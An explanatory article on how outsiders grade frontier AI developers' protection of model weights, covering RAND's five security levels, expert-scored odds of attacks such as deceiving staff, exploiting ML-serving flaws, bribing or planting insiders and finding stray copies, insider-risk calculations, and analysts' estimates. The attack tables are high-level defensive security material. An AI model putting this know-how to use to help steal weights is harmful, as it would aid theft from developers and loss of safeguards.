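# Outside assessments of how well frontier AI developers protect their model weights

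## What is assessed: model weights, security levels and the evidence

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable in the world. The valuable part of such a model is a set of files. Outsiders, including research institutes, forecasters, former employees, people who write reports for governments, safety raters and journalists, have tried to judge how hard those files would be to steal. Most use a five-level scale that RAND, an American policy research organisation, published in 2024, and most put the leading developers around levels 2 and 3. They usually have no access to the systems they are grading.

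### Model weights

A current AI model consists of an enormous collection of numbers, called weights, and a fixed scheme for calculating with them, called the architecture. Training sets the weights by running huge amounts of data through the model and repeatedly adjusting each number slightly. The finished model's abilities come from the resulting values. An engineer could memorize the architecture and leave the company with it, as *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) points out, but the weights of a frontier model run to terabytes.

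Model weights cost far more to produce than to use. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Someone who has the weights needs only the architecture and the computing power to run the model. A thief might work out the architecture from the structure of the weights, and RAND put the cost of computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word).

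An ordinary customer of a closed model sends requests to the developer's servers, where the developer can log them, refuse them or close the account. A thief running a private copy avoids these controls. Many of the safeguards are also in the weights, according to the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026), so whoever has the weights can train the model further to remove them and then pass on the unrestricted version. That person would face none of the reputational, legal or commercial pressure that keeps companies careful, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review written for governments. For a rival state, the main benefit may be the time saved, since a successful theft could wipe out years of another country's lead.

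The size of the files helps the defender. Romeo Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, compares the 2 terabytes that a weight thief must move with the single kilobyte that could hold a valuable research secret. An egress limit, which caps how fast data can leave a system, therefore slows the theft of weights far more than the theft of such a secret. At one megabyte per second, for example, copying 2 terabytes would take about 23 days, during which the defender might notice.

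### RAND's five levels

RAND sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to how many skilled people an operation has, how long they work on it and how much they can spend. A security level (SL) is the protection that would probably defeat the class with the same number. The figures below come from the 2024 study. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, reprinted them unchanged.

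| Level | Attacker it is meant to defeat | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
| SL2 | OC2: professional hackers looking for easy targets | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking tools, no access |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates, and insiders | About ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's legitimate access |
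| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state services | About 100, in varied professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

Each budget covers one operation. A state service can reuse the hacking tools and listening posts it already owns, so RAND warned that one more attack costs it far less than building the capability from nothing. The $10 million budget at OC4 therefore buys such a service much more than it would buy a newcomer.

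The steps are also uneven. The attacker's budget grows tenfold from SL1 to SL2 and a hundredfold from SL2 to SL3. When outsiders place the leading developers in the lower-middle of the scale, they mean SL2 to SL3, a wide range that runs from a lone professional with $10,000 to a criminal team with $1 million.

SL3 is also the first level that requires protection against insiders, meaning people with legitimate access who steal on their own initiative or because someone has bribed or coerced them. RAND left insiders out of the SL2 threat model, although it called them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. It put them in OC3 with the crime syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment, though the measures overlap only in part. Under RAND's definition, a developer has not reached SL3 if it can reliably keep out a well-funded gang but could still lose its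 weights to one disgruntled senior researcher.

Even if a developer fully meets SL3, its weights may not be safe from foreign intelligence services, which begin at OC4. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

### Two meanings of "at SL3"

The claim that a developer is at SL3 may be a prediction that an attempt by a crime syndicate or an insider to take the weights would probably fail, or it may be a report that the controls for SL3 are in place. RAND's definitions are predictive, but for each level RAND also drew up a "benchmark", a list of measures that it estimated to be the minimum for meeting the definition. The SL3 list includes centralised storage for the weights, software interfaces that make copying difficult, approval by more than one person for sensitive access, decoy systems to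 catch intruders, a programme for spotting insider threats, and attack exercises by an elite outside team. RAND called these benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", but a list is easier to check than a prediction, and people do use the benchmarks as a standard.

A developer can install everything on the SL3 list, pass an inspection and still have its weights stolen. Suppose one of its research teams copies the weights to a test server outside the guarded store and forgets about them. An inspector finds the store, the interfaces, the approval rules and the insider programme in place and passes the company, but a criminal group finds the test server. RAND gave extra, less secure copies as an example of how the weights could be lost from an otherwise comprehensive system. The stray copy does break the rule on centralised storage, but to catch the breach the inspector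 would have to find a copy that the company had forgotten it had.

Conversely, a developer with no decoy systems may stop the same gang by other means. RAND allowed for organisations that reach similar goals "in a slightly different way".

Google's published policy treats RAND's security levels as outcomes to achieve. Its safety framework, the document in which a developer states which model capabilities call for which protections, refers to levels "generally aligned with" RAND's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores such documents, quotes a footnote in which Google explains that it means RAND's "security goals and principles" and not the concrete measures. The evaluators called "generally aligned" a vague qualifier. Their criticism is fair, because an outsider can't check off a goal as they could a specific measure. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier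 Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, complicates the comparison further with a "Security Level 2+". According to the newsletter summary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this level takes RAND's SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, the OC3 attackers that SL3 is meant to stop. A developer at "2+" has therefore started work on SL3 without claiming to have reached it.

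The outcome reading also has a gap, because RAND never put a number on "likely". For his forecast, Dean counted a developer as being at a level only if it had a 95 percent chance of withstanding an attempt by the matching class of attacker to steal frontier weights in under two months. That is strict for a single attempt, but if a defence fails 5 percent of the time, ten independent attempts give the attackers about a 40 percent chance of at least one success. RAND estimated that the top cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year across all their targets combined. Two analysts who agree on every fact about a company could still give it different levels if one considers a single attack and the other a campaign.

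The experts whom RAND interviewed largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2. On SL3 they differed over details, some wanting slightly more and some slightly less. They disagreed deeply about the levels above that. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker in the world, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The experts also agreed more readily on which measures belong on a list than on which matter most. This is mildly encouraging for assessments of today's developers, because the dispute there is between SL2 and SL3, where the list is a fair guide to actual security.

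It can also be unclear what a level applies to. RAND's definitions describe a system, and it considered five settings in which a developer has to protect weights: training, research, internal use, the public service, and copies that run on a customer's premises. A company may protect its training cluster well but its research machines badly. RAND states that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another, so a single grade for a whole company ought to reflect the least protected route to the weights. Analysts have also applied the scale to research secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a developer could reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its algorithmic insights. Here "SL" always refers to weights.

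### What outsiders have to go on

RAND (2024) said in the press release for its study that none of the security measures it considered most urgent was widely used. Outsiders have five kinds of evidence about developers' security since then.

Analysts' estimates are the most common. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the research organisation FAR.AI's site, says that the developers' security levels are "not publicly stated anywhere" and then offers her own estimate. Analysts can see published policies, staff numbers and the general state of the art, and can ask people in the industry, but they can't see how a company has configured its systems or whether the controls work, so they have to make assumptions. Dean assumed that around 1,000 employees at each leading American start-up could interact with the weights in their daily research, and he drew some of his forecasts from anonymous polls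 at security workshops. Some of RAND's experts held that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, so an error in Dean's figure of 1,000 could shift the estimate by a level.

Insiders can testify to whether colleagues follow the rules and where copies of the weights are actually kept, but few of them see the whole system, and their knowledge ends when they leave. Journalists' unnamed sources also belong in this group, though readers get their accounts secondhand. The Financial Times reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, stood "at or just below" level 3. The report relied on two people familiar with the matter, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, and Reuters could not verify it.

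Raters score companies' documents, so they can compare what companies promise on the same questions in the same year, but can't tell whether any company keeps its promises. The 2025 evaluation gave Google 38 percent for its "key control indicators", the thresholds that set how strong protections must be, and the evaluators based that score on a policy. One passage they quote recommends security level 4 for models that can automate a certain amount of AI research. This recommendation concerns future models and doesn't describe Google's data centres.

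Only the developer can see all of its controls, logs and test-attack results, but it also chooses what to publish about them. It has a commercial reason to sound safe and, as RAND accepted, a legitimate security reason to withhold some details. Its admissions of weakness are therefore more credible than its assurances. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against government-backed hackers using advanced techniques. Claims made on a company's own scale, such as Anthropic's that it meets its ASL-3 standard, have to be translated into RAND's terms before they can be compared. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, some developers have made no public commitments on security.

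Security incidents are the strongest evidence but also the least complete. An incident proves that a particular route was open at a particular time, but it reveals nothing about intrusions that went undetected or that a company kept quiet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that there had been no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which a leading model of its day permanently escaped its developer's control, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Those were leaks, which is presumably why the later report does not count them as thefts. RAND also warned that most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of top-tier state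 attacks they knew of had never become public. The lack of publicly confirmed thefts is therefore some reassurance about OC2 hackers but very little about OC4 or OC5 attackers, because a competent theft would not appear in the public record.

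## RAND's 2024 study and what it said about laboratory practice

RAND's 2024 study, *Securing AI Model Weights*, did not grade the leading developers, though outsiders who do so mostly use RAND's scale. The study drew on conversations with senior security staff at frontier companies. It listed the protections those companies most urgently needed and reported that the companies had not fully put them in place.

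### How the authors worked

RAND released *Securing AI Model Weights* on 30 May 2024, following an interim version in 2023. Sella Nevo, who directed RAND's Meselson Center, wrote it with four RAND colleagues and Dan Lahav of the security company Pattern Labs. The study relied mainly on interviews with 32 experts, although its conclusion gives the number as 31. Eight were senior security staff at frontier AI companies, six held other senior posts there, and four were independent experts who had once worked at such organisations. The rest were six government specialists in national security, six prominent people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats.

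More than half of the interviewees knew a frontier developer from the inside, which gave the researchers much better access than published policies would have. But the researchers collected testimony and did not inspect anything. *Securing AI Model Weights* also doesn't link any remark about current practice to a company, so a reader can't tell whether a complaint came from one security chief or several. The company staff were commenting on benchmarks that others might later use to grade their employers, which may have given them a reason to prefer attainable ones. Where the advice conflicted, the researchers looked for "reasonable compromises".

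The RAND researchers used the interviews and published literature to compile a list of attack vectors, meaning methods that bring a thief closer to the weights. They included a method if they found a documented case of it working against a real system, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if more than one expert testified that attackers had used it in secret. The second criterion added several methods specific to AI. The final list has 38 vectors in nine categories, from deceptive emails to military takeover. The interim version had about 40, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*.

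Much of the documented evidence comes from outside the AI industry. To show that thieves benefit from stray copies of sensitive files, RAND cited a laptop with records on 17.5 million people, stolen from an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, and Uber database backups that attackers found in a poorly protected environment. These cases show that the method works, but not that any AI developer had left stray copies unprotected.

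RAND's researchers then estimated how likely each of the five classes of attacker was to succeed with each vector. They asked the experts for scores from 1 to 5, showed them the provisional results, collected corrections and held workshops where the experts could debate the scores in person. Each score stands for a band of 20 percentage points, so 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent and 5 a chance of more than 80 percent. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and the researchers encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought wrong. An unchallenged score may therefore reflect broad agreement, or may mean that nobody with the right knowledge examined it closely. The researchers discarded any opinion that known cases contradicted, and they described the published scores as a "center of mass" of expert opinion, not as mathematical averages.

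### One attack worked through

RAND's press release illustrated the scores with an attack on the machine-learning stack, the software and hardware that developers use to train and run models. Such an attack might begin with the program that serves a model to users. ShellTorch, one of the study's examples, was a way to run unauthorised code on TorchServe, a widely available program for serving models. An intruder who can run code on that server may be able to read the weights from its memory or use the server for the next step of the attack.

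An amateur has up to a 20 percent chance of success, and a lone professional has 20 to 40 percent. The largest jump comes next, to 60 to 80 percent for a crime syndicate. An ordinary operation by a state intelligence service also has a 60 to 80 percent chance, and only a state's top-priority operation exceeds 80 percent. RAND's explanation for the weakness of this target is that AI companies develop quickly and rely on unaudited code, so an attacker may need less skill at finding flaws than elsewhere.

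Other attacks have quite different profiles:

| Attack | OC1: amateurs | OC2: lone professionals | OC3: syndicates, insiders | OC4: standard state operations | OC5: top-priority state operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff into giving access | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Flaws in the machine-learning stack | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
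| Extra, less secure copies | 20–40% | 20–40% | 40–60% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Bribing an employee | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Planting a spy as a job candidate | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Working out the weights from a model's answers | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |

Nevo and colleagues estimated these percentages for an average technology company with only the basic protections of SL1. They counted an attack as successful if it brought the intruder nearer to the weights, even if several obstacles remained. If a theft required three such steps, each with an independent 70 percent chance, it would succeed about 34 percent of the time, though a real attacker could try a second route when the first failed. The figure of over 80 percent for the strongest states means that they would probably succeed at one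 kind of attack on such a company, but it is weak evidence of their odds of stealing weights from Google or OpenAI.

RAND used the scores to place protections on its five-level scale. Protections against an attack start at the security level matching the first class of attacker whose chance of success rises above the lowest band. For the machine-learning stack this happens at OC2, so the defences start at SL2. Defences against planted job candidates start only at SL4. RAND then adjusted the lists after further consultation.

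The study's counts don't always match. The text lists eight attacks that are likely infeasible for everyone below OC4 but feasible for states, the summary gives "about a dozen", and the published scores contain nine. These discrepancies don't undermine the method, but the scores organise expert opinion and don't measure anything directly. As with the security measures, the experts agreed less about states than about criminals. On attacks specific to AI, they largely agreed that nobody could be confident, and the study marks its scores for the machine-learning stack as liable to change very quickly.

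### What RAND reported about developers in 2024

In the summary of the study, RAND (2024) named eight measures that frontier developers should treat as urgent. Seven of them correspond to particular points in RAND's benchmarks:

| Priority measure | Lowest level at which RAND called for it |
|---|---|
| Write a security plan that covers all the main ways of stealing the weights | No particular level |
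| Keep all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems with restricted access | SL2 |
| Reduce the number of people authorised to access the weights | SL3 |
| Harden the software through which people use the weights, so that they can't easily copy them | SL3 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | SL3 |
| Build several layers of defence, in case one fails | SL3 |
| Hire advanced outside teams to simulate realistic attacks | SL3 |
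| Use confidential computing, which protects the weights even while a processor is working on them | SL4 |

According to RAND's press release, which leaves out the security plan and so lists only seven of these measures, none was "widely implemented" and all were feasible within a year. The study's summary is more cautious. It describes the measures as "not yet comprehensively implemented in frontier AI organizations" and most of them as feasible within about a year if companies gave them priority. It singles out confidential computing as harder than the others, and the study elsewhere describes that measure as not yet ready for production use.

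The difference affects what one can conclude about the companies. A developer that had moved nearly all its weights to a guarded store, but still let one research team keep its own copy, would have implemented the first measure widely but not comprehensively. According to the press release, most companies had barely started, but the summary's wording also fits an industry in which every company had done part of the work. The summary deserves more weight than the press release because it is part of the study itself, which was peer reviewed.

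According to RAND, many of the experts understood that organisations, including frontier developers, had already adopted many of the listed mechanisms, "especially at the lower security levels". RAND did not name the companies or say which mechanisms they lacked.

RAND assigned no security level to any developer, or to developers as a group, in the study's summary or seven chapters. It called judging which real systems meet which requirements a "challenging and even controversial task" because circumstances differ and experts disagree. RAND offered the benchmarks so that companies could compare their own systems with them.

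It would therefore be wrong to write that "RAND puts the labs at SL2", though someone could try to derive the claim from what RAND did report. Five of the eight priority measures first appear in the SL3 benchmark, so developers that hadn't fully adopted them didn't meet it. This half of the argument makes it unlikely that the typical developer was at SL3 in May 2024, though one company could have been ahead of the others, since RAND wrote about frontier organisations collectively.

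The claim that the developers had at least reached SL2 is much weaker. RAND called the centralisation of all copies a "critical component" of SL2, but listed it among the measures that developers had not comprehensively implemented. SL2 also requires every control from SL1, and RAND's main concern at that level was to leave no blind spots, so a company that had adopted "many" of the basic mechanisms could easily fall short. Taken literally, the study supports placing developers below SL3 but doesn't establish a minimum level. A lower-middle grade may still have been right in 2024, but it would need evidence from another source.

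### What the authors said afterwards

Two months after publication, Nevo discussed the study on the 80,000 Hours podcast, in an interview that Rodriguez and Harris (2024) published as *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. He called machine-learning infrastructure "shockingly insecure" and less secure than other software. He said that companies were rushing products to market, that nobody usually audited the processors' firmware, and that the tools for training models depended on large collections of third-party code. Some of these tools came with a warning that they were not meant for secure environments.

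Nevo was describing tools that much of the industry shares, and a careful company can isolate or rewrite a weak one. His remarks make it more plausible that developers started with weak security, and they support the high scores in the machine-learning row, but they don't show how much any one company had fixed.

Nevo also calculated the risk of a leak by insiders. He doubted that any chief executive could find 50 employees and be 98 percent sure that each would never steal the weights. Even then, if all 50 had full read access, the chance that none of them would leak the weights would be 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36 percent (Nevo said 37), leaving almost a two-thirds chance of a leak. To cut that risk to 10 percent, the executive would have to be about 99.8 percent sure of each employee.

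The 98 percent is an assumption, and the calculation treats each employee's decision as independent and sets no time limit. It also doesn't establish how many people at any developer had full read access. But it does explain two of the priority measures. A company can reduce the number of people able to leak the whole file by shrinking the group with full access, or by giving most staff an interface that lets them use the model without copying it. Some of RAND's experts disputed that drastic cuts in access were necessary or feasible, though this dispute matters less the better the interface is.

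In a later talk, *The AI Security Landscape*, Nevo said that many of the problems he and Lahav had warned about had "not been sufficiently addressed." The two mentioned the sudden fame of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which suggests the talk took place in early 2025. Nevo gave two recent examples. OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a copycat model on another model's answers. Meta had disclosed a critical flaw in its Llama software that allowed outsiders to run malicious code on the server where the weights were stored.

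Neither example involves the theft of weights from a closed developer. Distillation uses the public service and does not take the weights themselves. The Meta case was a software flaw, and the talk included no report of anyone using it to break in. The examples confirm that two attacks on RAND's list were realistic, but they give less evidence about whether OpenAI, Google or Anthropic had acted on the eight priorities. Lahav also has a commercial interest in the subject because he runs a security company, now called Irregular (Irregular, *Securing AI Model Weights*).

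In the talk, Nevo imagined a policymaker telling a developer, "You are now at, for example, security level 3", and then asking it to aim for level 5. He was illustrating how a non-specialist could use the scale, not rating any company, so the quotation could mislead out of context. A passing remark by Lahav is more informative about where the companies stood. He said that many of them were worried about the cost and effort of "getting to SL3 or SL4 or SL5". Companies worried about the cost of getting to SL3 had presumably not reached it, although he named none and was explaining why the field needed better cost estimates.

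### After 2024

RAND's finding about the eight measures describes the spring of 2024. By RAND's estimate, a company that started on them at once could have had most of them in place by the middle of 2025, so the finding is not a reliable description of developers today.

The companies' own reports cover only some of RAND's eight priorities. In October 2023, before the study, OpenAI said that it did not distribute the weights of its unreleased and proprietary models to anyone except its partner Microsoft, and that it was "continuing to invest" in safeguards against insider threats, according to VentureBeat. Seven months later, RAND still listed insider threat programmes as incomplete across the industry. Both statements can be true, because a company may invest in a programme for years before it works. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had put its ASL-3 security standard into effect, but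 in August 2026, more than two years after RAND's study, it conceded that its measures were not enough against sophisticated insiders. Neither company's statements show how many of the eight priorities are now in force across the industry.

RAND published a follow-up report on 20 July 2026 about algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways of stealing these insights and adapted the five levels to them. The adapted levels are meant to add to appropriate protection for the weights. They also found that people are a weaker point for insights than for weights. A researcher can give away a valuable idea in a conversation or a conference talk, and the experts consulted for the report considered such routes through people highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

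In the summary, RAND wrote that the measures at the lower levels match industry practices which most frontier developers "might already be implementing". This is the nearest RAND has come to a favourable remark about the industry's current security, and it is very guarded. RAND doesn't define "lower" or cite a survey of companies there. The summary also describes the measures for levels 1 and 2 as ones that most organisations "could implement quickly", and includes level 3 among the steps that developers can probably begin today. Neither description suggests that RAND knew developers had finished this work.

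The 2026 remark also cannot be used to measure progress since 2024, because the two findings concern different sets of protections and could both have been true at the same time. The 2024 finding was that developers had not fully adopted a set of urgent protections, most of them belonging to SL3. The 2026 remark was that they may have adopted the basic ones.

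## Analysts' estimates of security levels in 2025 and 2026

RAND did not grade the developers itself, but between February 2024 and May 2026 four people used its scale to publish grades for the leading developers as a group. A few others guessed at the levels of individual companies. The four differed in how much contact they had with the companies and in what they meant by level 3, and none reported having inspected the systems they graded.

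### A guess from February 2024

The familiar estimate of SL2 to SL3 predates RAND's final study. Jeffrey Ladish gave it as his "informed guess" about most developers in a February 2024 talk, the text of which is titled *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. He thought they could fend off most opportunistic attackers but not every well-resourced criminal group, and that even a moderately resourced state operation would get through. He also said that companies might vary quite a bit.

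Ladish runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. In 2022 he was one of two part-time members of Anthropic's security team, and he left the company that year. By the time of the talk, the team had a few dozen people and planned to double. He had known it from the inside only when it was much smaller, and he described his remarks on Anthropic as an outside view. He had also talked to RAND's authors, who influenced his thinking "a lot", but he said he wasn't speaking for them.

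He argues largely by analogy. In 2022, a loosely organised group called Lapsus$, whose members Ladish described as not far off teenagers, stole source code and 71,000 employees' login details from Nvidia. It got in by deceiving staff, without needing any unknown software flaws. It also broke into Microsoft and the login provider Okta. If Lapsus$ could breach companies of that size, it could breach a young AI company too, which makes it hard to believe that the whole industry was solidly at SL3 in early 2024. The analogy doesn't show which AI companies were better prepared than Nvidia.

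Ladish described level 3 as protection against fairly well-resourced non-state attackers and didn't mention insiders. RAND's definition includes insiders, so a company with weak protection against its own staff would rate higher on his version of the scale than on RAND's.

### The AI 2027 forecast

In April 2025, Dean published the most detailed estimate, as part of a scenario in which AI advances very quickly through 2027. He put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 for weights in December 2024 and thought Google "might be" at level 3. He expected the leading American companies to stay at level 2 through 2025 and reach level 3 in 2026.

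Dean had no inside view of the companies and inferred the grade from how he supposed they worked. He regarded OpenAI and Anthropic as start-ups with real but young security efforts. He assumed that about 1,000 people at each could interact with the weights in their daily research, and guessed that important protections "probably" relied on tools such as Nvidia's confidential computing. He concluded that the risk from insiders kept the companies at level 2. He rated Google higher because it was a more established technology company, and gave no further evidence.

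The forecast of level 3 in 2026 depends on incentives. In Dean's view, secrecy was less valuable during 2025 because DeepSeek had released open models close to the frontier, and companies gained more by letting many researchers work with the weights directly. He expected AI to speed up AI research enough in 2026 that a lead over China, which he put at about six months, would be worth guarding. The main technical step would be to restrict the fast internet connections out of the data centres.

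That motive seems to have developed more slowly than he supposed. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project checked its scenario's predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that the measurable ones were coming true at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. AI's contribution to software research was among those behind schedule. The post doesn't discuss security levels, and companies may have tightened their security for other reasons.

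Dean rounded the forecast's levels down to whole numbers, which also hides some of the change between years. An appendix gives the leading American company, under the pseudonym OpenBrain, unrounded scores of 2.2 in December 2024, 2.7 in December 2025 and 3.3 in December 2026. If the score rises steadily during 2026, the company reaches 3.0 around the middle of the year. But Dean defined each level as a test that a company passes or fails, so it isn't clear what a score of 2.7 would mean.

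Dean required a 95 percent chance that the defence would succeed, while RAND requires only that it be likely to hold. A company that would stop four out of five criminal operations arguably meets RAND's definition of SL3 but clearly fails Dean's, so the difference in definitions may explain part of the gap between his rating of 2 and other people's ratings of 3.

Dean's two-month time limit could cover the whole attack or only the copying. If it covers the whole attack, it makes the test easier, because RAND gives a crime syndicate several months and a state service a year or more. If it covers only the copying, the thief must reach a minimum speed, which for 2 terabytes is about 0.4 megabytes per second, slower than many home internet connections. Dean lists the copying speed a thief would need at each date, which favours the second reading, but his early entries don't fit it. At the speed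 he gives for December 2025, copying a 4-terabyte model would take four months.

The polls are of limited help in estimating companies' current security levels. None of the published questions was about the level a company had reached. At a workshop in Berkeley in November 2024, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would most likely steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030. Dean took this as a sign that current security was far from adequate against states. That may well be true, but a state could be expected to steal weights from a company at SL1, SL2 or SL3, so the result doesn't help to choose between SL2 and SL3.

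In a second forecasting poll, held online in January 2025, ten participants put the chance of a data centre the size of OpenAI's planned Stargate cluster meeting SL5 before 2028 at 41.5 percent. Dean raised this estimate because his scenario assumed faster progress and more government help. He used the polls as starting points for the later years of the forecast, while the grade for December 2024 depends on his assumptions about staff.

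### The insider arithmetic

Dean assumed that in late 2024 about 0.5 percent of the people with privileged access at the leading American company were leaking secrets to China, either as spies or under pressure. He said this was roughly consistent with the rate of spies among the 1,000 most important people on the Manhattan Project. He expected the share to peak at 1 percent in 2026.

If each of *n* people independently has the same probability *p* of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table gives this chance for Dean's rate, his 2026 peak and two much lower rates.

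| Share of staff compromised | 1,000 people with access | 200 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Over 99.9% | 87% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 99% | 63% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 63% | 18% | 10% |
| 0.05% | 39% | 10% | 5% |

At Dean's rate, a company that gives 1,000 people access is almost certain to have at least one bad insider. Cutting access to 100 people, a drastic change for a research company, would still leave a chance of about 40 percent. To be 95 percent sure that nobody was compromised, the company would have to limit access to ten people, which is close to the low tens that some RAND experts wanted.

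A compromised employee still has to get the weights out. Suppose each one makes a single attempt, and the company wants to keep the total chance of losing the weights to 5 percent, which is Dean's standard. At a compromise rate of 0.5 percent, its controls would have to defeat about 99 percent of attempts if there are 1,000 people, and about 90 percent if there are 100. This is why a limit on outgoing data matters so much for SL3. Someone with permission to read the weights has already passed the login checks and guards, so the volume of data leaving the building may be the only sign of the theft.

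Protection against insiders is therefore the main obstacle to moving from RAND's SL2 to SL3, and better defences against outsiders won't be enough to overcome it. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, so a company can reach it while a thousand researchers work directly on the weights. To reach SL3, it has to reduce that number or build tools that let people use the weights without being able to copy them. Both take time away from research, and a company that makes these changes alone may fall behind its competitors.

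The 0.5 percent figure could easily be wrong. Dean used it for the theft of research secrets, and his definition of privileged access covers sensitive documents, not weights. The figure also includes people working for a foreign power, whose operations belong to OC4 and OC5. The insider SL3 is meant to stop may just be angry or open to a bribe, and the share of such people could be lower or higher. The Manhattan Project was also a wartime government programme, and its rate includes only the spies identified since.

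Dean's second poll is a weak check on his estimate. Its ten participants considered an American government project with 200 top researchers, chosen to avoid spies, and put the chance that at least one was a spy or had been coerced at 51 percent. That implies a rate of about 0.36 percent per person, which is close to Dean's estimate, but the participants were also guessing. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nevo gave the example of an executive who is 98 percent sure of each employee. That implies a rate of 2 percent, four times Dean's estimate.

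If the true rate is higher than 0.5 percent, the chance for 1,000 people hardly changes, because it is already 99 percent. If the true rate is ten times lower, the chance is still 39 percent, far more than a 95 percent standard allows unless other controls are good. The rate would have to fall to about one person in 20,000 before a company could give 1,000 people free access and meet the standard without other controls. A lower rate does mean that a company could cut access by less. At 0.05 percent, limiting access to 100 people would be enough without other controls, while at 0.5 percent it wouldn't come close.

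The conclusion that OpenAI and Anthropic were below SL3 depends less on the 0.5 percent than on the figure of 1,000 researchers, and particularly on what "interact" means. If most of them could only send jobs to a guarded system and ten people could copy the file, the formula should use ten, and Dean's estimate of level 2 might have been too low. He had no way to see whether this was the case. Anthropic's admission in August 2026 that its measures fell short against sophisticated insiders suggests that it, at least, hadn't solved the problem by then.

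### Thiergart's estimate and the SL5 Task Force

In her talk *Security* on 30 May 2025, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were "just finishing SL2, getting solidly to SL3". She thought that a few of the most advanced might have started on some SL4 work, and that others were still much lower.

Her contacts were probably the best of the four. With Philip Reiner, chief executive of the Institute for Security and Technology, she leads the SL5 Task Force, which prepares for the possibility that developers will one day need the highest level of protection. At the time it had about 40 members from across the industry. She said her figures on companies' staffing were informal and came from "engaging with these companies", and her security estimate presumably came from the same source. Such conversations are better evidence than inference from a distance, but outsiders cannot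 check them, and she named no company when she gave the grades. The task force also needs the companies' cooperation, which gives it a reason not to embarrass them.

Thiergart also said in the talk that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, though she expected companies to phase this out. RAND considers it critical to SL2 to keep all copies on a few guarded systems, so a company with weights on laptops hasn't finished SL2, however good its other defences are. The grade of "just finishing" may therefore have been too high for some companies.

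A company that is "doing some SL4," as she puts it, has adopted some measures from RAND's list for that level. It may still fail to meet SL3, because one badly protected copy of the weights can make the other protections ineffective.

The spread that Thiergart described matters more for security than the midpoint. A foreign intelligence service that wants a frontier model, and doesn't much care whose, can steal from the least protected company whose model is good enough. If a few developers are far below SL2, an industry "at SL2 to SL3" may be only about as hard to steal from as those few.

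The SL5 Task Force states in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice at frontier developers does not reach SL5. It thinks that on the present path SL5 will probably not arrive before AI can automate AI research. Nevo, the lead author of RAND's study, wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the United States would be "years away" from protecting frontier systems against hostile states if it suddenly had to. He added that no existing facility or plan could both make full use of a frontier system and defend it against a hostile state's operation.

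In March 2026 the Task Force, which by then had a technical group of about 100 people, published the first draft of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The acknowledgements include OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former security chief of Google DeepMind, though being listed doesn't imply endorsement. Probably no other outside group had as many people who knew the developers' current security levels, but the draft doesn't assign a level to any developer. It describes some of its requirements as "significant departures" from standard practice.

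The requirements would keep weights in enclaves with no outside connection, each within one building, and allow only tested and signed code to run there. Anyone moving more data than the enclave's limit allows would have to carry it out on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

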